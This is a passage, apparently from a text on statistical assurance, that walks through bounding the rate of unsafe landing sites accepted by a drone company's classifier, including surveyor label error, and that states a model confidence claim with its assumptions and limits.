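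The labels are a weaker part of the guarantee. Suppose nobody has rechecked the sites, but earlier audits of the same surveyors suggest that they wrongly label at most 0.2% of all sites as safe. The classifier accepts only about 40% of sites, so these errors could add about 0.5 percentage points to the risk among accepted sites. After also allowing for chance variation in the 40% figure, the bound on that risk is 0.83%.

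Zhao gives a model claim for a customer-support system that specifies the users, the version, the unit of use, the severity of failure, the limit and the confidence. The drone company could word its claim in the same way:

> With 95% confidence, at most 0.83% of the sites that version 4 accepts in this city are unsafe to land on. This assumes that future proposals come from the same distribution as our random sample of 3,000, and that our surveyors wrongly labelled at most 0.2% of sites as safe. The figure is an average over accepted sites and may not hold for a particular site or type of site. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks or later versions. We will withdraw it if our monitoring shows that the sites have changed.

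If the company revisits all 1,200 accepted sites with an accurate method and finds none unsafe, it can drop the assumption about its surveyors and lower the figure to 0.25%.
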